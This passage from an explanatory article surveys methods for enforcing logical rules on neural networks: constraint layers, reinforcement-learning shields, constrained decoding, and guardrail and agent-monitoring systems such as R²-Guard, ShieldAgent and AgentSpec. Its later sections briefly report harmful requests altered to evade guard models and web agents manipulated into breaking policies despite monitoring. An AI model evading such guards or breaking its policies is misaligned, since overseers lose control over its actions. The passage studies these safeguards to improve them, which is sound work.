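With ten values per variable, each extra connection can multiply the time by ten. No known method avoids this growth in every case, because the preparation also determines whether all the rules can be true together, which is an NP-complete problem.

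For large problems, a designer therefore has to write the rules so that the width stays small. Konathala and colleagues tested Casper on maps from the game *Warcraft*, where the network has to find the path with the lowest total weight between opposite corners. If the rules describe which neighbouring squares belong to the path, the width grows with the size of the map. They instead described a walk, with one variable for the position at each step. Each position then depends only on the one before, so the width is 1. The walk may cross itself, so they removed any loops afterwards.

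Even then, preparing the rules for a 30 × 30 map took 32 hours. Removing squares that the walk could not occupy at a given step cut this to 16 minutes. Konathala and colleagues say that Casper needs no problem-specific engineering beyond writing the rules, but in this case writing the rules took considerable engineering.

### Valid paths and good paths

Konathala and colleagues trained the same type of image network with several methods, each limited to five seconds per training example. The table gives the percentage of test maps on which the predicted path was valid (it connected the two corners) and the percentage on which it also had the lowest possible total weight.

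| Method | 12 × 12: valid | 12 × 12: cheapest | 30 × 30: valid | 30 × 30: cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 62.5 | 59.7 | 6.4 | 5.1 |
| CTSketch | 62.8 | 60.4 | 6.1 | 5.1 |
| Semantic probabilistic layer | timed out | timed out | timed out | timed out |
| CCN+ | 100 | 74.2 | timed out | timed out |
| Casper in training only | 60.5 | 57.8 | 9.4 | 5.7 |
| Casper at run time only | 100 | 78.3 | 100 | 11.5 |
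| Casper in both | 100 | 78.7 | 100 | 12.1 |

The guarantee comes from using the layer at run time. A network trained with Casper but run without it produced about as many invalid paths as an ordinary network. Adding Casper to an already trained network worked almost as well as using it throughout, and the differences are within the variation between runs. *Multi-Label Classification Neural Networks with Hard Logical Constraints* argues that C-HMCNN's layer makes sense only with a matching training method. That may be true for hierarchies of labels, where the network can learn to rely on the layer, but it doesn't seem to apply to these maps.

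On the larger maps, every path Casper produced was valid, but only 12.1% had the lowest possible cost. About 40% were within 10% of the minimum. The main limitation seems to be the network's predictions. In a further experiment with a modified network, Konathala and colleagues used an exact search for the best path that moves only down or right, and it found a lowest-cost path on only 6.3% of the maps.

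A better way to find good paths is to have a network estimate the cost of each square and then run a standard shortest-path program, which always returns a valid path. A-NeSI, which works this way, found a lowest-cost path more often than Casper did on both sizes of map. Konathala and colleagues left such methods out because the program does the search and the network only estimates costs. This is reasonable in a study of constraint layers, but it means the table does not show the best way to find a path. Constraint layers are most useful when nobody has a program that can calculate the answer from simpler predictions.

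Sudoku shows another limit on scale. The rules for a whole board connect too many squares for Casper to process at once, so it handled each row, column and box separately. The guarantee doesn't extend to the whole board, because each square belongs to a row, a column and a box, and correcting a row can create a duplicate in a column or box. Casper still raised the share of boards that a neural solver completed correctly to 66%, compared with 25% for CTSketch.

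### Can enforcing rules reduce accuracy?

A layer that corrects invalid outputs may change the wrong value. *Synthetic Neurosymbolic Task Generation with Controlled Constraint Complexity* (Buleshnyi, Zombori and Benedikt, 2026) compares CCN+ with two alternatives on artificial tasks with true-or-false outputs. One alternative passes each invalid output to a logic solver, which finds the valid output that differs in the fewest values. The other, a *sequential model*, predicts the outputs one at a time, taking the earlier ones into account. The model is not given the rules and must learn them from examples.

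| Clauses per output | Change in accuracy: CCN+ | Change in accuracy: solver | Change in accuracy: sequential model | Violations: plain network | Violations: sequential model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +1.0 | +3.9 | +7.5 | 10.5% | 1.1% |
| 3 | 0.0 | +2.9 | +6.2 | 8.7% | 0.4% |
| 4 | −1.6 | +1.6 | +3.1 | 4.0% | 0.0% |

The changes are relative to the plain network. The changes for CCN+ are about as large as their margins of error, so it probably made little difference. The solver gives the same guarantee as CCN+ and improved accuracy in every case. On tasks with numerical outputs, the solver reduced errors, while a layer that corrects the numbers one at a time increased them. That layer also failed to finish its preparation when there were more than two clauses per output.

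The smallest correction is not always the safest. If the network returns "red, go", a solver can satisfy the rule by changing either value, and by its distance measure "not red, go" is as close as "red, stop". The designer has to specify that the colour is fixed. In the worst case, finding the closest valid output can also take too long for a moving car.

The sequential model is a serious alternative to constraint layers. It was the most accurate, and in the last row it broke no rules. It doesn't guarantee this, but Buleshnyi and colleagues suggest adding the solver, which would. Their tasks are artificial, and all the training examples obeyed the rules, which made the rules easier to learn. Annotators of real data make mistakes, as they did on ROAD-R.

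### What a valid output can still get wrong

The guarantee covers how a network's outputs relate to each other, not whether they are true. If the network misses a red light, or has learned the wrong meaning for "red", the output "not red, go" satisfies the rule even though the car drives through a red light.

A layer also enforces only the rules in its file. If the file has no rule about pedestrians, the layer does nothing to protect them, and if a rule is mistaken, the layer still enforces it on every input.

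Outputs that obey a rule can still be wrong most of the time. In another of Konathala and colleagues' tests, a network read 1,024 handwritten digits and separately predicted their sum, and Casper made the digits and the sum agree. The predicted sum was correct in only 2.4% of cases. Konathala and colleagues warn that such errors may go unnoticed because every output looks valid. Without the layer, a mismatch between the digits and the predicted sum would have revealed an error. A designer can keep this warning by recording the network's original outputs and having someone check cases where the layer made a large correction.

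## How are rules enforced on a system that acts over time?

A car can obey the rule "if the light is red, do not go" at every moment and still end up too close to the light to stop. For example, suppose a simplified car can move up to 3 spaces per second and change its speed by 1 each second. The light is red, and the car is moving at speed 2 with 4 spaces left before the stop line. If it accelerates to 3, it has 1 space left after a second and has not yet broken the rule. But in the next second, even braking to 2 takes it over the line. A constraint layer that checks one action at a time would permit the acceleration.

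*Temporal Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (Vannieuwenhuyze, Mimouni and Du Mouza, 2026) gives two reasons why rules are hard to enforce over time. A rule can depend on events that are arbitrarily far apart, and some violations cannot be corrected.

### Writing rules about time

*Linear temporal logic* (LTL) extends ordinary logic with operators for time. Its formulas are true or false of a *trace*, a sequence of moments with the facts that hold at each one:

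- G p ("always"): p holds now and at every later moment
- F p ("eventually"): p holds now or at some later moment
- X p ("next"): p holds at the next moment
- p U q ("until"): q holds now or later, and p holds until then

The red-light rule becomes G(Red ⇒ ¬Go). To keep the car from waiting forever at a green light, a designer can add G(Green ⇒ F Go), which means "whenever the light is green, the car eventually goes".

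A car breaks the red-light rule at a definite moment, and nothing it does later can undo that. Rules with this property are called *safety* rules, and shields usually enforce rules of this kind. No finite recording can show that a car has broken G(Green ⇒ F Go), because the car might still go later. A deadline solves this problem, since a car that must go within 30 seconds has broken the rule if it hasn't gone by then. "Until" can unexpectedly cause the same problem, because G(Red ⇒ (¬Go U Green)) also requires the light to turn green at some point, which the car cannot control.

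### The classical shield

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and learns which ones bring the most reward. Its *policy* gives each action a probability in each situation. An agent that explores freely will also try dangerous actions. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) prevent this with a shield that they build in four steps.

1. They translate the temporal specification into an automaton, a machine with finitely many states that records whatever the rule needs to know about the past.
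2. They write an abstract model of the environment, which lists what can happen after each action. The model needs no probabilities, but it must include everything that can really happen.
3. They combine the two into a *safety game* between the agent and an environment that may do anything the model allows. A program marks every state that breaks the rule. It then marks every state in which each available action could lead to a marked state, and repeats this until nothing changes. From any unmarked state, the agent can stay safe forever.
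4. In each state, the shield permits the actions that lead to an unmarked state whatever the environment does.

For the simplified car at a red light, the program marks "1 space left, speed 3", because the car crosses the line even if it brakes. It also marks "2 spaces left, speed 3", because braking only delays the violation by a second. With 3 spaces left at that speed, the car has just enough room to stop, so that state stays unmarked. The shield therefore blocks the acceleration in the opening example and lets the car brake or hold its speed.

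Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a water tank that must neither run dry nor reach 100 litres. Its valve lets in up to 2 litres per second and, once opened, must stay open for at least three seconds. The resulting game has 602 states, and the shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, because up to 6 more litres could flow in before the valve can close.

The shield can give the agent a list of permitted actions, or it can replace a forbidden action after the agent has chosen it. Replacement also works for a trained agent that cannot be retrained. However, the agent may never learn to avoid forbidden actions, so the shield has to stay in place after training.

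#### What the guarantee assumes

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the agent never breaks the specification, and that the shield blocks an action only if some environment consistent with the model could produce a violation after it. The proof assumes that the model covers everything the real environment does, that the shield receives correct information about the current state, and that the agent starts in an unmarked state.

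The model strongly affects the car's behaviour. If the model allows a light to change from green to red without warning, the shield makes the simplified car slow down before every green light. If the model includes at least one second of amber, the car can keep its speed, because when amber appears it either has the 3 spaces it needs to stop or crosses the line within that second. In a city whose lights have no amber, a shield built on this second model would let the car run a red light.

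The agent also wins the game if an event occurs that the model excludes, so the shield may permit every action afterwards. A designer should add a safe fallback for this case.

In the experiments, computing each shield took two seconds or less. A simulated car without a shield was still crashing into walls at the end of training, while the shielded car never crashed and learned faster. In the video game *Seaquest*, the shield prevented all violations without changing the score. Conditions in these tests were nearly ideal for the shield. In *Seaquest*, for example, it got its information directly from the simulator, while the agent had to learn from screen images.

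### Shields that use probabilities

A camera gives a probability of 0.8 for "red", but a classical shield needs a definite answer. Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, use the probability itself. The designer writes a ProbLog program that calculates how likely each action is to be safe. The shield multiplies the policy's probability for each action by this number and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

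new P(a) = P(a) × P(safe given a) / Σ_b P(b) × P(safe given b)

If the light is red with probability 0.8, going is safe with probability 0.2 and stopping with probability 1:

- go: 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, which becomes 0.12 / 0.52 = 0.23
- stop: 0.4 × 1 = 0.40, which becomes 0.40 / 0.52 = 0.77

Conditioning the network's outputs on the rule also gave "go" a probability of 0.23, but it lowered the probability of "red" as well, whereas the shield changes only the action probabilities. Yang and colleagues prove that the shielded policy is always at least as safe as the original under the program's safety estimates. In this example, the probability of a safe action rises from 0.52 to 0.82.

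That still leaves a probability of 0.18 that the car runs a red light. The table compares this with a shield that rounds the camera's estimate to "red" or "not red" and forbids "go" when the result is "red". The policy gives "go" a probability of 0.6 in both rows.

| Probability that the light is red | Runs a red light: no shield | Shield that forbids outright | Probabilistic shield |
|---|---|---|---|
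| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0 | 0.18 |
| 0.4 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.19 |

A shield that forbids going outright is safer when the light is probably red, but when the probability of red is 0.4, it treats the light as certainly not red and does nothing. The probabilistic shield, like conditioning, only lowers the probability of "go" from 0.95 to 0.79 at the light that is probably red. For a rule this important, a designer might do better to forbid going whenever the probability of red exceeds, say, 0.05, and accept some unnecessary stops. Yang and colleagues' comparison doesn't include a shield with such a strict threshold.

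#### Results

Yang and colleagues train the policy through the shield and add the semantic loss to penalise unsafe policies. They tested this on three simulated tasks: collecting stars near fires, a version of *Pacman* with moving ghosts, and car racing. Each agent trained for 600,000 steps, with five runs per setting. The noisy sensors were networks with over 99% accuracy.

| Compared with | Violations, perfect sensors | Violations, noisy sensors | Reward, noisy sensors |
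|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | −50.2% | −51.3% | +4.5% |
| Shield that forbids outright | −25.7% | −24.5% | +6.5% |
| The same, but sometimes accepting any action | not reported | −13.5% | +6.7% |

The probabilistic shield roughly halved the number of violations during training, which is useful but far from a guarantee. Its advantage over forbidding unsafe actions outright was about as large with perfect sensors as with noisy ones, so better handling of noise cannot be the main reason for it. Yang and colleagues' explanation is that an agent behind an ordinary shield learns as if it had freely chosen the actions it executed, which can lead it to a poor policy.

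In car racing, the car committed 18% more violations with the shield that forbids unsafe actions outright than with no shield, even when the sensors were perfect. The sensors detected nearby grass but not the car's momentum, so an action that looked safe could carry the car off the track a moment later. This shield does not solve a safety game, and Yang and colleagues excluded shields that require a full model of the environment.

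A probabilistic shield can look further ahead if the program describes future steps, but the cost rises steeply. These are the figures for *Pacman*:

| Steps ahead | Size of the compiled circuit | Evaluation time (seconds) | Violations (normalised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 116 | 0.01 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 1,073 | 0.08 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 8,246 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 373,676 | 27.39 | not tested |

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) adds that future steps can be cumbersome to specify exactly, and extends these shields to *options*, actions that last for several steps.

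### Carrying rules through a sequence

Logical constraints can also apply to a model that predicts or generates whole sequences. If each moment has ten possible states, there are 10²⁰ possible sequences of 20 moments, too many to list. *Relational Neurosymbolic Markov Models* (De Smet, Venturato and colleagues, 2024) avoids listing them by assuming that each state depends only on the one before. The method keeps a limited number of sampled states. For each sample, it calculates the probabilities of the possible next states, sets those of forbidden states to zero, and draws the next state. The computation therefore grows linearly with the length of the sequence, not exponentially. But it uses only the constraints up to the current step, so on its own it would not prevent the simplified car from accelerating too close to the light.

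In one experiment, models were given a list of moves and had to generate images of a character making them on a grid in the game *MiniHack*. On a 10 × 10 grid, the neuro-symbolic model put the character in the right place in 89.6% of cases, compared with 30.6% for a transformer, the standard architecture for sequences. The transformer's images were slightly more accurate pixel by pixel. An earlier neuro-symbolic system did not finish a single ten-step sequence on a 3 × 3 grid within six hours. The neuro-symbolic model's logical states obeyed the game's rules by construction, but its images still showed the character in the wrong place in 10.4% of cases.

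De Smet and colleagues could also add a rule after training. They banned the area to the right of the starting point, and in the example they show, the character stayed where it was whenever an instruction would have moved it into that area.

In another experiment, the models predicted whether enemies would kill the character. All training sequences had 10 steps and one enemy on a 10 × 10 grid. The table gives balanced accuracy in percent, where random guessing scores 50.

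| Grid | Steps | Enemies | Transformer | Neurosymbolic model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 (as in training) | 10 | 1 | 75.7 | 64.5 |
| 10 × 10 | 10 | 2 | 68.6 | 78.1 |
| 10 × 10 | 20 | 1 | 50.4 | 67.7 |
| 10 × 10 | 20 | 2 | 16.1 | 57.5 |
| 15 × 15 | 10 | 1 | 78.5 | 57.2 |
| 15 × 15 | 10 | 2 | 67.9 | 75.6 |
| 15 × 15 | 20 | 1 | 50.5 | 71.9 |
| 15 × 15 | 20 | 2 | 41.5 | 77.1 |

The transformer did better than the neurosymbolic model on data like its training data, but worse in six of the seven new settings. De Smet and colleagues say their neurosymbolic model performed well in all seven, which is generous given that two of its scores were about 57%. They leave reinforcement learning to future work, so these results do not show how well the method would control an agent.

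### Allowing a small risk

A classical shield blocks any action that could lead to a violation, however improbable. On a real road, this might leave a self-driving car with no permitted action except parking. Limiting the risk of each action separately is not enough, because small risks add up. A car that runs each red light with probability 1% has a 63% chance of running at least one of a hundred lights.

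*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák et al., 2026) shows that a common type of probabilistic shield has this weakness, and proves that no shield can both keep the total risk within a limit and allow every safe policy. Suppose a car is randomly assigned route A or route B with equal probability, each route has a shortcut that always ends in a crash, and the specification allows a total risk of 0.5. A policy that takes the shortcut on only one route has a risk of 0.5, which is allowed, but a policy that takes it on both has a risk of 1. When the car is on route A, the shield has no information about what the agent would have done on route B, so it must risk either exceeding the limit or blocking a policy that was within it.

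The agent can supply this information. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent a risk budget and requires it to divide the budget among the possible next states before it acts. In the example, the agent could commit the whole budget to route A in advance. The shield can then permit every policy that is safe in its model.

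Their shield also works without exact probabilities of what will happen, because it uses the worst value in a confidence interval. Suppose that a car's brakes fail in 2 of 100 tests on a wet road, and the specification allows 5%. The estimate of 2% is within the limit, but a 95% confidence interval extends to about 7%. A shield that used only the estimate would let the car drive, but theirs would not. With 20 failures in 1,000 tests, the interval would extend only to about 3%, and their shield would let the car drive. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues found that shields based on single estimates can violate the safety limit. Their own shield is guaranteed to keep the risk below the limit if the intervals contain the true probabilities, which they do with a chosen level of confidence.

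### When the shield's information is wrong

*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) considers a system whose movements are known exactly but whose camera makes mistakes. It estimates an interval for each error rate from labelled data. Suppose that a car's camera reports green for 1% to 5% of red lights and for 95% to 99% of green ones. If both colours were equally likely beforehand, the probability of red after one report of green is between 1% and 5%. The shield uses the worst case, 5%, so it blocks "go" if the designer requires 99% certainty that the light is green. A second report of green lowers the worst case to 0.3%, and the shield then allows "go".

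This calculation assumes that the camera's errors depend only on the true colour. But consecutive images share the same glare or fog, so if one is wrong, the next probably is too. The guarantee covers a limited number of steps and holds only if the true error rates lie within the intervals. A new city or new weather can change those rates. The version with the guarantee was too slow for the largest test problems, and a faster version based on sampling has no guarantee.

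An older type of shield ignores error rates and considers only which readings are possible in each state. This is safer but often useless. If the camera can ever mistake red for green, no number of green readings rules out red, so the car never goes. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) instead has the camera network return a set of states that very probably contains the true one. In its case study, the agent reached unsafe states less often than with a shield that assumes perfect perception. Scarbro and Mangal object that this method's guarantee can fail when the agent visits different situations from those in the calibration data.

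Most shields also require the designer to know how the environment behaves where safety is concerned, which *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes as a strong assumption. Several methods now learn this behaviour, and each needs a different assumption in return:

- *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) updates its estimates while the agent acts, but the designer must know which states can follow which, and the environment must not change.
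- *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) learns the dynamics from data, but needs a backup policy that is already safe.
- *ProSh* (2025) needs no model of the environment, but its guarantee depends on the accuracy of a learned estimate of risk, and its theory covers only environments without chance.
- *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) allows conditions such as friction to vary, but limits only the average rate of violations, and only if the model's prediction errors usually stay within a known bound.

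## Can logical rules govern large language models and their agents?

A large language model (LLM) writes text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a program picks one. An LLM becomes an agent when a program carries out the actions that its text requests, such as sending an email or transferring money. Engineers cannot simply prove that such a model obeys a rule. *A Survey on Neuro-Symbolic Auditing* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that the work of verifying a neural network grows exponentially with its size, so LLMs cannot be verified without drastic simplification. Designers therefore apply rules from outside the model. They can restrict the tokens it may produce, have another program judge the text, or check each action before it happens.

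### Restricting the text as the model writes it

The usual way to restrict tokens is *masking*, as described in *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023). A parser reads the text so far and returns every token that could come next in a valid text. The program sets the probabilities of all other tokens to zero, rescales the rest and picks one. Like a constraint layer, masking makes every completed output valid, however poor the model is.

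Masking can also change a model's answer. Suppose a driver asks an LLM whether to drive on at a red light, and the required format allows only the answers "Yes" and "No". The model starts with "Yes" with probability 0.9 and "No" with probability 0.1. After "Yes", it would stop only 1% of the time and otherwise add "once the light turns green", which the format forbids. After "No", it would always stop.

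| First token | Model's probability | Chance of a valid continuation | With masking | With correct conditioning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.9 | 0.01 | 90% | 8% |
| No | 0.1 | 1 | 10% | 92% |

Masking keeps both first tokens, because each can still lead to a valid answer, and then forces the model to stop after "Yes", so the driver gets a plain "Yes" 90% of the time. Correct conditioning works on complete answers, just as a conditioning layer works on whole possible worlds. "Yes" alone has probability 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 and "No" alone has probability 0.1, so "Yes" should appear in 0.009 / 0.109, or about 8%, of cases.

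According to *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024), the distortion arises because masking commits to a beginning even when its most likely continuations are invalid. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) gives an example with five-digit binary strings, where a string that starts with 0 may contain only zeros. Of the 17 valid strings, 16 start with 1. If the model assigns all strings the same probability, 00000 should appear one time in 17, but with masking it appears half the time.

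*Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) proves what the exact correction is. Write h for the probability that the model, without any restriction, would complete a given beginning validly. Then

correct P(token) = P(token) × h(text including the token) / h(text so far)

In the example, h is 0.109 before the first token and 0.01 after "Yes", which gives 0.9 × 0.01 / 0.109 = 0.08 again. Calculating h is difficult because h is a sum over all possible continuations, and their number grows exponentially with length. A program could avoid the calculation by generating texts freely and discarding the invalid ones, which gives exactly the right distribution. That would take about nine attempts per answer here, but about a million for a rule that the model satisfies once in a million texts.

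### Looking ahead with a simpler model

In *Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models*, Zhang, Kung and colleagues (2024) estimate h with a second, much simpler model. Their method, Ctrl-G, has four steps.

1. They generate millions of texts with the LLM and train a *hidden Markov model* to imitate them. This model moves between hidden states, and each state has fixed probabilities for the next token and the next state. It writes badly, but a program can calculate its probabilities exactly.
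2. The designer writes the rule as a finite automaton, the kind of machine that classical shields use. For the rule "the text must contain 'gets cold'", the automaton needs three states: nothing found yet, "gets" just found, and the whole phrase found.
3. Working backwards from the end of the text, a program calculates the probability of satisfying the rule from each combination of a hidden state and an automaton state.
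4. At each step, the program multiplies the LLM's probability for each token by the hidden Markov model's estimate of h and rescales the results.

A token that makes the rule impossible to satisfy gets an estimate of exactly zero, so every output obeys the rule. Poor estimates for other tokens affect only how often each valid text appears. If the hidden Markov model estimated h as 0.02 after "Yes" and 0.9 after "No", Ctrl-G would answer "Yes" 17% of the time instead of 8%.

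In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a sentence has to end with "in the park". A masking program attached the phrase to unrelated words about something "heavily secured", whereas Ctrl-G produced a sentence about a man and a woman walking in the park.

Ctrl-G was tested on continuing stories and on inserting text into them. The rules required up to three given phrases, a certain length, or both. Ctrl-G used an LLM with 7 billion parameters and a hidden Markov model with about 2 billion. It was compared mainly with GPT-4, which had the rules in its instructions. Human annotators who did not know the rules rated the quality of the text from 1 to 5.

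| Task | System | Obeyed the rules | Average quality | Obeyed the rules, with quality above 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing a story | GPT-4 | 57% | 4.40 | 56% |
| Continuing a story | Ctrl-G | 100% | 4.08 | 92% |
| Inserting text | GPT-4 | 36% | 3.44 | 24% |
| Inserting text | Ctrl-G | 100% | 3.67 | 79% |

The 100% figure follows from the method, so it would hold with any LLM. GPT-4's figures are less informative today, because the model dates from 2023 and later ones may follow such instructions better. The comparison also put GPT-4 at somewhat of a disadvantage. For each task, the researchers generated 128 texts with every system and kept the most probable one from each. They could have checked GPT-4's 128 texts against the rules and discarded the failures, but did not try this.

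A trained classifier can also estimate h, but without the guarantee. On a task that required each sentence to contain several given words, two such methods, FUDGE and NADO, succeeded in 47% and 89% of cases, while Ctrl-G again reached 100%. Ctrl-G's extra computing time per token grows with the size of the automaton but not with the length of the text.

Researchers have since tried other ways to reduce the distortion. *AdapTrack* (2025) is designed to preserve the ratio between the model's probabilities for any two valid texts. *GrammarRL* (2026) keeps masking on and trains the LLM with rewards based on the complete text, so the model can learn to avoid beginnings that lead to bad results. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) reports that an earlier method, grammar-aligned decoding, approaches the correct distribution in the limit. It also finds that a constraint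 that matches the desired programs helps a 2-billion-parameter model more than a 32-billion-parameter one. Larger models probably make fewer of the mistakes such a constraint prevents.

All these methods apply rules to strings of tokens. An automaton can stop an LLM from writing "go" in an answer about a red light, but it would let "drive on" through unless the designer had also listed that phrase. Enforcing a rule about what a text means requires something that can judge meaning.

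### Judging text with weighted rules

Companies often run a *guardrail model* alongside an LLM to estimate the probability that a user's request or the LLM's answer is unsafe. These models often give separate scores for categories such as self-harm or violence. In *R²-Guard*, Kang and Li (2024) connect these scores with weighted rules. Some rules link a category to the overall verdict, as in "self-harm ⇒ unsafe", and others link one category to another, as in "instructions for self-harm ⇒ self-harm".

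One version of R²-Guard puts the rules in a Markov logic network, which sums the weighted probabilities of all possible worlds. Suppose the classifiers give "self-harm" a probability of 0.7 but "unsafe" only 0.4, and the first rule has weight 2. The world with self-harm and a safe verdict breaks the rule, so its probability stays at 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. The other three worlds satisfy the rule, so the network multiplies their total probability of 0.58 by e² ≈ 7.39. After rescaling, the probability of "unsafe" is 0.63. If "self-harm" had been 0.1, "unsafe" would have risen only to 0.42.

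The number of worlds doubles with each added category. The second version therefore groups related categories and processes one group at a time in a probabilistic circuit. With 12 categories in three groups of four, it evaluates 3 × 2⁵ = 96 worlds instead of 2¹³ = 8,192. Kang and Li report that the circuit takes 6% of the network's inference time and detects unsafe text about as well.

In July 2024 Kang and Li compared R²-Guard with eight other guards on six datasets. The scores below are areas under the precision-recall curve, which Richardson and Domingos also used for their university data. ToxicChat contains real conversations with a chatbot. TwinSafety is Kang and Li's own set of difficult pairs, such as a question about killing everyone in a video game and the same question about a village.

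| Guard | ToxicChat | TwinSafety | Average of six datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.617 | 0.607 | 0.733 |
| LlamaGuard | 0.698 | 0.737 | 0.772 |
| ToxicChat-T5 | 0.885 | 0.607 | 0.776 |
| Highest score from these three | 0.882 | 0.653 | 0.816 |
| R²-Guard (circuit) | 0.909 | 0.757 | 0.869 |

The fourth row is the fairest comparison, because it uses the same three classifiers as R²-Guard. The rules add about 0.05 to the average, which is a real improvement but much smaller than the 30.2% advantage over LlamaGuard on ToxicChat reported in the paper's abstract. Most of that advantage comes from including ToxicChat-T5, which scores 0.885 on ToxicChat without any rules.

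R²-Guard also flagged 99% of harmful requests that the researchers had altered to evade detection, compared with 75% for the fourth guard in the table. That test contained no safe requests, so a guard that flagged everything would have scored 100%. It also favours R²-Guard's rules. A world with the verdict "unsafe" satisfies every rule of the form "category ⇒ unsafe", so with positive weights these rules can only raise the probability of "unsafe". The precision-recall scores are better evidence because they also reflect false alarms.

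To add a category, a designer adds a classifier for it and writes rules that connect it to the other categories. The existing classifiers don't need to be retrained.

### Checking an agent's actions

Chen, Kang and Li (2025), in *ShieldAgent*, apply weighted rules to agents that use websites. They prepare the rules before the agent starts work:

1. GPT-4o, an LLM, extracts individual policies from documents such as the EU AI Act or a company handbook and translates them into temporal logic.
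2. GPT-4o rewrites vague rules so that a program can observe whether each condition holds, and merges duplicates. Human experts can then correct the result.
3. A program groups the rules by action, so that a request to delete data calls up only the rules that concern deletion.
4. Training on safe and unsafe actions gives each rule a weight.

When the agent proposes an action, ShieldAgent searches the agent's history, examines the screen and uses other models to decide whether each condition is true. It then compares the world where the agent acts with the world where it does not. Suppose that deleting a file breaks only the rule "delete data only with the user's consent", which has weight 2. The world with the deletion has probability 0.12 and the other has 0.88, so ShieldAgent classifies the deletion as unsafe. With a weight of 0.1, the probabilities would be 0.475 and 0.525, and a designer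 who tolerates a difference of 0.1 would let the deletion through. Chen and colleagues chose finite weights because some extracted rules may be wrong and would cause too many false alarms if they were hard rules. With finite weights, however, no policy is absolute, even if the designer would want it to be.

Their test set has 960 instructions in six web environments, including a shop and GitLab, a site for sharing code. They manipulated an agent into breaking policies, and human annotators checked which rules it had broken. The table averages the results for two kinds of manipulation.

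| Guard | Correct verdicts | False alarms | Broken rules identified | Seconds per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with the whole policy | 74.6% | 7.1% | 31.5% | 6.5 |
| GPT-4o, one rule at a time | 81.8% | 16.6% | 72.0% | 77.7 |
| GuardAgent, an earlier LLM-based guard | 83.1% | 12.5% | 63.0% | 60.5 |
| ShieldAgent | 91.1% | 4.8% | 90.1% | 32.5 |

Checking one rule at a time finds more violations than using a single prompt, but each extra check can raise a false alarm. ShieldAgent avoids many of these false alarms by checking only the relevant rules and weighing them together.

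ShieldAgent gave weaker results in a more realistic test, where it monitored a working agent step by step and gave it feedback. The share of completed tasks that complied with all policies rose from 45% to 64% on average, and from 23% to 51% on GitLab. The agent still broke a policy in more than a third of the tasks it completed, probably in part because ShieldAgent only advised the agent, which could respond badly to a correct warning.

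#### Rules with a trigger, a check and an intervention

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, use hard rules in a small programming language. Each rule names an event that triggers it, conditions to check and an intervention. The red-light rule could look like this:

```
rule @stop_at_red
trigger red_light_detected
check is_moving
enforce invoke_action(brake)
end
```

AgentSpec can also ask the user for permission, tell the LLM to reconsider, or end the task. Ordinary code usually decides whether a condition holds. For the rule "do not pour liquid onto anything that water would damage", the code looks up the object in a list, which contains a houseplant but not a laptop.

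Wang and colleagues tested the language on three kinds of agent:

- **A robot in a simulated home.** Without rules, the agent completed up to 79% of the dangerous tasks in a category, such as pouring water onto a laptop. With 12 rules it completed none. Its success rate on safe tasks fell from 59% to 54%.
- **A self-driving system.** The car obeyed the law in all eight test scenarios, including one in which it had previously entered a junction on red. The rules came from earlier work on the same scenarios, so this result says little about other situations.
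- **An agent that writes and runs code.** The researchers gave it 750 risky instructions. It tried to run code in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of them, or 79%.

The paper's own figure for code is "over 90%". The difference seems to come from two categories in which the rules flagged nothing and the researchers found that the agent's code lacked the requested flaw. Without those categories, the share is 91%. The researchers inspected the 333 flagged programs and judged 58 harmless, so about one alarm in six was unnecessary.

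AgentSpec took less than 3 milliseconds on average to evaluate its rules' conditions, compared with 10 to 25 seconds for the agent's whole task. ShieldAgent is thousands of times slower because it uses models to decide whether conditions hold. AgentSpec loses much of this speed advantage when a rule requires a user or an LLM to intervene. Unlike a classical shield, it also has no model of what will happen next, so a rule can trigger too late for a car to stop.

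Wang and colleagues also had OpenAI's o1 model write the rules. For the self-driving system, those rules prevented violations in five of the eight scenarios but failed in both scenarios involving traffic lights.

### A commercial service

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells a service called Automated Reasoning checks, which compares an LLM's answers with a written policy. According to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, a customer uploads a document, then reviews and tests the logical rules and variables that the service extracts from it. When a chatbot answers a question, an LLM translates the exchange into values for the variables, and a logic program checks them against the rules. *VERAFI* (2025) reports that the LLM translates into SMT-LIB, a standard input language for such programs.

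For example, a policy might grant parental leave only after 12 months of employment. If a chatbot tells an employee with eight months' service that she is eligible, the LLM should translate this as "months = 8, eligible = true". The logic program then finds the contradiction and identifies the rule the answer breaks. The service returns these findings but does not block the answer, so the customer's software decides whether to show it, rewrite it or ask the user for more information.

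AWS claims that its Automated Reasoning checks have "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses" (*Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, 2025). This is the company's own best-case figure. AWS repeated it in June 2026 when it extended the service to Australia (*Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney*, 2026).

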